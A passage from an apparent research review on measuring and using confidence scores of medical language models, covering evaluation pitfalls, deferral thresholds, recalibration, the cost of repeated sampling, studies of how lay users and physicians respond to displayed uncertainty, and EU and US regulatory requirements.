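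Sampling settings affect only some uncertainty methods. In Penny-Dimri and colleagues' obstetrics study, a higher temperature improved semantic entropy, but it would not have changed a score based on a single most probable answer. Aichberger and colleagues tuned the temperature separately for each general question set, but medical studies often choose one in advance, which will make sampling methods look weaker in medicine than on trivia.

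Errors in the answer key lower the measured AUROC most for strong models. If a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but the key is wrong on 5% of questions, the AUROC falls from 1 to about 0.76 for a model that is really right 95% of the time, because nearly half of its marked errors are good answers with high confidence. For a model that is right 60% of the time, it falls only to about 0.97. Expert keys are harder to check than trivia keys, as the near-chance results in speech-language pathology suggest.

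Small samples make AUROC estimates noisy. With 400 questions, half of them answered correctly, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.05. AUROCs from two such sets have to differ by about 0.07 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. At 90% accuracy, there are only 40 errors, so the margin is wider.

Several of these problems often occur together, as in Wu and colleagues' near-chance results on medical questions. Difficulty and subject are also hard to separate on general questions. In *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) found worse calibration on Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, than on their other general question sets. They suggest difficulty, ambiguity and unfamiliar material as causes.

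### How much of the claim survives

The comparison of TriviaQA with BioASQ controls for more of these factors than the others. It used the same models, the same kind of judge and a free-text format for both sets, but it did not control for accuracy. The comparison of SciQ with TriviaQA also used the same models and a free-text format, but it tested only one method. The MedQA comparisons changed the format along with the subject.

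On this evidence, uncertainty methods do not always do worse on expert questions than on general ones. Drops of 0.05 to 0.10 are common, but GPT-4 showed gains of similar size, and scores can differ by more between two general sets. The evidence that expert questions change the ranking of the methods is even weaker. The ranking held in the best-controlled comparison and changed far more between two general sets.

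However, BioASQ is a limited stand-in for clinical work because its questions are about biomedical facts, such as the target of a drug, rather than patients. No comparison here tests several methods on both general questions and patient cases with the same models, answer format and grading. A team could do this with fairly little effort by giving the same models both kinds of question, with and without answer options, and reporting every method's results on all four combinations.

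Until someone tests this, a trivia result is a reasonable first guess for medical questions if the model and answer format are the same, but a poor guide if the trivia answers were two words long and the medical ones are paragraphs.

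## Using confidence scores to decide which answers a person checks

A confidence score saves a doctor time only if the doctor doesn't have to check every answer. Systems usually handle this by deferral, which means they release an answer if its score reaches a threshold and otherwise withhold it or pass it to a person. Since no score separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, the doctor will check some right answers, and some wrong ones will be released unchecked. Both numbers can be estimated from published figures.

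### A thousand licensing questions

GPT-4o got 89% of the US licensing questions right in the test by Bentegeac and colleagues. At the best threshold for the probability of the answer letter, 79% of the right answers and 13% of the wrong ones passed. At the best threshold for stated confidence, 66% of the right answers and 26% of the wrong ones passed.

| Per 1,000 answers | Letter probability | Stated confidence |
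|---|---|---|
| Released | 717 | 616 |
| Released but wrong | 14 | 29 |
| Sent to a person | 283 | 384 |
| Sent to a person but right | 187 | 303 |

The doctor does 101 fewer checks with letter probability than with stated confidence, and misses half as many errors. The 283 answers with the lowest letter probabilities contain 96 errors, while a random sample of 283 would contain about 31. Even so, two in three checks would find nothing wrong, compared with nearly four in five using stated confidence.

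These figures are slightly optimistic, because Bentegeac and colleagues chose each threshold using the same answers they tested it on. The table is also accurate only if the person checking the answers spots every error. If that person overlooked a quarter of the 96 errors, another 24 would get through, which is more than the threshold let through.

### Choosing a threshold

Bentegeac and colleagues used the threshold with the largest gap between the two pass rates, a standard choice called Youden's *J*. This method doesn't account for how much harm a missed error does.

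Suppose a score $p$ really is the probability that an answer is right, a check costs $c$, and a missed error costs $L$. Releasing the answer has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$, so a check is worthwhile when that exceeds $c$, which means when

$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

If missing an error is 50 times as bad as having to check an answer, the doctor should check every answer with a score below 98%. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold rises to 99.9%. For a model that is right 89% of the time, Youden's threshold is the best choice when missing an error is about nine times as bad as a check. That ratio may be reasonable for a question about clinic opening hours, but it is far too low for one about a drug dose.

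The formula works only if the scores are calibrated. If they aren't, a hospital can still find a good threshold by trying several on answers it has already checked.

### Harder questions

The 2% error rate among GPT-4o's released answers depends on its 89% accuracy. The table below shows how a thousand answers would divide if accuracy fell to 60% on harder cases and the pass rates stayed the same. The last row shows actual results for GPT-3.5, which had 60% accuracy on the same examination and used its own threshold.

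| Model and score | Accuracy, % | Released | Released but wrong | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, letter probability | 89 | 717 | 14 (2%) | 283 |
| GPT-4o, letter probability, harder cases | 60 | 526 | 52 (10%) | 474 |
| GPT-4o, stated confidence, harder cases | 60 | 500 | 104 (21%) | 500 |
| GPT-3.5, letter probability | 60 | 544 | 148 (27%) | 456 |

The error rate among released answers rises from one in 50 to one in ten, even though letter probability separates right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as before. The pass rates would probably change, however. GPT-3.5's letter probability let through 37% of its wrong answers, and GPT-4o's might also let through more than 13% on questions that are harder for that model. A hospital that set its threshold using exam questions wouldn't detect the rise in errors unless it kept checking a sample of the released answers.

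*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* includes an early test of deferral with a model of similar ability, Google's Flan-PaLM. The model answered each MedQA question 41 times, and the researchers withheld its answer when too few of the 41 agreed. With 45% of the questions withheld, accuracy on the rest was 82.5%. The model's main result on MedQA was 67.6% accuracy. If that was its accuracy before deferral, then for every 1,000 questions the researchers would release 550 answers, about 96 of them wrong, and withhold 450, about 222 of them right.

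The researchers call the analysis preliminary and say the score, which found about 70% of the errors, "may be reasonable". But GPT-4o later did better on such questions without withholding any answers, so a hospital in that position would have gained more from a better model than from a threshold.

### Recalibration with local cases

Recalibration relabels each raw score with the rate of right answers observed at that score in a set of reference cases, which should be questions like the ones the hospital will ask. There are several ways to do it:

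- Histogram binning sorts the reference answers into groups by score and gives each group its observed accuracy.
- Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down as the raw score goes up.
- Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers.

With only two groups, GPT-4o's letter probabilities would become 98% above the threshold and 66% below it. Its stated confidence would become 95% and 79%. Both scores would then be perfectly calibrated on these questions, but with stated confidence the doctor would still have to check 101 more answers, and twice as many errors would go unchecked.

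Recalibration can greatly reduce calibration error. *A Study of Calibration as a Measurement of Trustworthiness* tested nine models on 13 sets of biomedical text tasks, such as picking out the patients, treatments and outcomes in a research paper. It measured error with a version of ECE that gives partial credit for partly correct answers. Before recalibration, the average error was 42.0% for stated confidence, 27.3% for sample consistency and 44.2% for a hybrid of the two. After isotonic regression or histogram binning, the best averages were between 0.1% and 4.1%. Low calibration error doesn't show that the scores would help someone choose which outputs to check.

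The choice of recalibration method matters when the threshold is fixed. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* used language models to predict clinical outcomes from data on sepsis, gastric cancer and leukemia. The models' raw probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1 and had very poor Brier scores. Recalibration improved these scores to about the level of the best conventional methods. Isotonic regression gave some patients identical scores, which slightly lowered the AUROC. Platt scaling compressed the probabilities into a narrow range, and on the gastric cancer and leukemia data this led to decisions with lower net benefit than the raw probabilities gave. Net benefit credits correct alarms and subtracts a penalty for false ones.

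Platt scaling can change net benefit even though it keeps the patients in the same order, because net benefit depends on which patients score above a given threshold. If a hospital checks every answer below 98% and no recalibrated score exceeds 90%, the doctor has to check every answer, however good the ranking is.

Local recalibration also takes more cases than one might expect. If a hospital verifies 200 released answers and finds four errors, the observed error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 5%. The reference cases have to resemble the later ones. In the example of harder cases, answers labeled 98% based on the exam questions would be right only 90% of the time. One specialty can differ from the hospital's average in the same way, and the hospital must recalibrate for each new version of the model.

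### What repeated answers cost

Letter probability requires almost no computation beyond a single pass, but 10 to 15 samples require generating 10 to 15 times as much text. Software can often process the question once and reuse the result, which helps if the prompt contains a long patient record, but it still has to generate each answer separately.

Bentegeac and colleagues call repeated sampling impractical for clinical use because it takes too much time and computing. The time matters more than the money, since at Wienholt and colleagues' prices for GPT-4o, measuring semantic entropy would cost about 72 cents per question, compared with about 0.7 cents for a single pass.

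If a doctor spends five minutes on each check, the difference of 101 checks between the two scores for GPT-4o amounts to more than eight hours of work, which could easily cost a hospital more than $720. Sampling would therefore be worth paying for if it improved discrimination that much, at least for work that can run overnight. It is less attractive when a doctor is waiting with a patient.

Better calibration alone is a poor reason to ask a model the same question many times. On the ultrasound cases in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, sample consistency over 20 repeats had an ECE of 0.304 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.340 for the confidence stated in the first answer. For Gemini 3 Pro, the ECE was 0.168 compared with 0.208. Recalibrating the single stated score could probably have reduced ECE more.

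Taking the most common of several answers can also make the final answer more accurate. With 11 answers, this raised Flan-PaLM's accuracy on MedQA by more than seven points but lowered it on PubMedQA. Sampling more answers costs more and doesn't help if the model repeats the same error every time.

### How lay users respond to displayed uncertainty

Some systems show every answer with its uncertainty and leave the reader to decide what to check. Whether this works depends on how readers use the uncertainty.

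Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024) had 404 people answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some worked without AI, and the others saw answers from a fictional search engine, half of which were correct. In two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in an impersonal form. Participants could look up anything they liked.

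When the system used the first-person hedge, people agreed with it less often and their own answers were more accurate. The impersonal hedge had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, the gain in accuracy appeared to come from people relying less on the system's wrong answers, though they still relied on them to some extent.

The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right. The gain probably came from people thinking harder or consulting other sources once they had doubts. Almost any doubt is useful when a system is wrong half the time. If answers are right 89% of the time, random hedges could do more harm than good, because people would mostly be doubting right answers.

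A later experiment found no gain in accuracy. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people without medical jobs eight medical questions and prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Each group of 48 saw the same answers with a different display:

| Display | Agreed with the AI, % | Final answer right, % |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4 | 65.7 |
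| One stated score for the whole answer | 65.7 | 61.7 |
| A stated score for each step of the argument | 66.9 | 64.6 |
| Words shaded by token probability | 73.0 | 64.8 |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Shading the words raised agreement with the AI by about six points, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The step-by-step display reduced checking. People who saw it opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and ran fewer searches. They also became less confident in their own answers.

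Villavicencio and colleagues attribute these effects to the level of detail, but the displays also differed in how they looked and where the scores came from. A bar, a diagram and colored words might affect people differently even if they showed the same information. The researchers deliberately kept answers with overconfident scores because current models produce such scores. Their results are a reason for caution about displaying typical scores, but they don't show that people would ignore good ones.

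### How clinicians respond

Physicians can judge an answer for themselves, so they may respond differently. The largest recent experiment tested citations instead of confidence scores. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and gave a final answer. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

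Physicians accepted wrong advice from the AI much more often when they found its citations convincing. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician switched to a wrong answer in 15 of 23 cases if at least one source seemed to support the AI, and in 2 of 25 if none did. The numbers are small, and the cause could run partly the other way, because a physician who already believes an answer may be more inclined to think its sources support it.

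Support from a source was also a fairly good sign that the system's answer was right. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, the system was right on 143 of the 154 answers with support and 25 of the 38 without. A hospital that checked only those 38 answers would find 13 of the 24 errors. The other 11 would reach the doctor with a source that seems to support them. A high confidence score could also make a wrong answer look reliable, and the letter-probability threshold would release 14 such answers per thousand.

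A useful signal also doesn't necessarily improve the doctor's decision. Zhou and colleagues had experts diagnose 200 cases with help from their fine-tuned model. The model agreed with 148 of the experts' 162 correct initial diagnoses but only 10 of their 38 incorrect ones, so reviewing the 42 cases where they disagreed would have uncovered 28 of the 38 mistakes. Yet the experts' diagnostic accuracy hardly improved. They did get 10.7% better at recognizing when a case was uncertain and 26.3% better at explaining why.

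In a small test of *DiagLink* (2026), a diagnostic assistant that displays likelihood scores, physicians trusted its 17 correct diagnoses more than its 19 incorrect ones, though they may have recognized the correct ones without relying on the scores. Clinicians in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* were right 62.5% of the time when a decision aid was right and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong, but they tended to be more confident with the aid whether or not it was correct. Trainee general practitioners interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* said that language models mostly eased their doubts by confirming what they already thought, and one described a "false sense of security".

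Giving people more information about an AI system can also reduce their trust in it when that trust is deserved. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a telehealth experiment on strep throat in which the AI's recommendations were always correct. Trust averaged 4.95 for a familiar clinical score and 4.65 for an AI display that included performance figures.

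### Reliance is not a patient outcome

All these studies measured agreement, trust, checking or the accuracy of answers to prepared cases. None followed patients to find out whether displayed uncertainty or deferral led to fewer wrong treatments. Improvements on these measures may not reduce wrong treatments, because a doctor may check an answer and still miss the error, or may catch it later without a score, when a test result comes back.

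There is little evidence on how medical language models in general affect patient outcomes. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* calls it an open question how to use them at the bedside in a way that consistently improves outcomes. The teleconsultation review rated the certainty of the evidence as low for better diagnosis and very low for referrals and testing. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) reviewed 78 studies, of which nine took place in real clinical use and six were controlled trials. A trial of deferral would be fairly simple to design. Clinics would use the same model with or without a confidence threshold, and researchers would count treatment errors and measure the time spent on checks.

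### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include medical software that needs outside certification. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, override it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. According to Kim and colleagues, the draft of this article required developers to find and evaluate ways of preventing over-reliance. The adopted text is weaker, since being aware of over-reliance doesn't necessarily prevent it. Article 15 requires developers to declare the system's accuracy and how they measured it.

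These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set them to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a further delay.

A 2016 US law exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. A confidence score alone would do little to meet this condition, because it gives the doctor no reasons to review. Citations are a more obvious way to meet it, but they also made wrong answers persuasive to the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment.

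Neither the US exemption nor Articles 14 and 15 mention calibration. A developer could report that a model is 89% accurate and display 99% confidence beside every answer, and those provisions do not specifically require anyone to compare the two numbers.

About 95% of early medical evaluations of language models measured accuracy, but only about 1% measured calibration or uncertainty. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*, a more recent review, still found inconsistent reporting of calibration. Human oversight gets more attention, with 44 of Ferreira and Rosa's 78 studies specifying some form of it. Only nine described monitoring after deployment, which is how a hospital would find out that its confidence threshold had stopped working.
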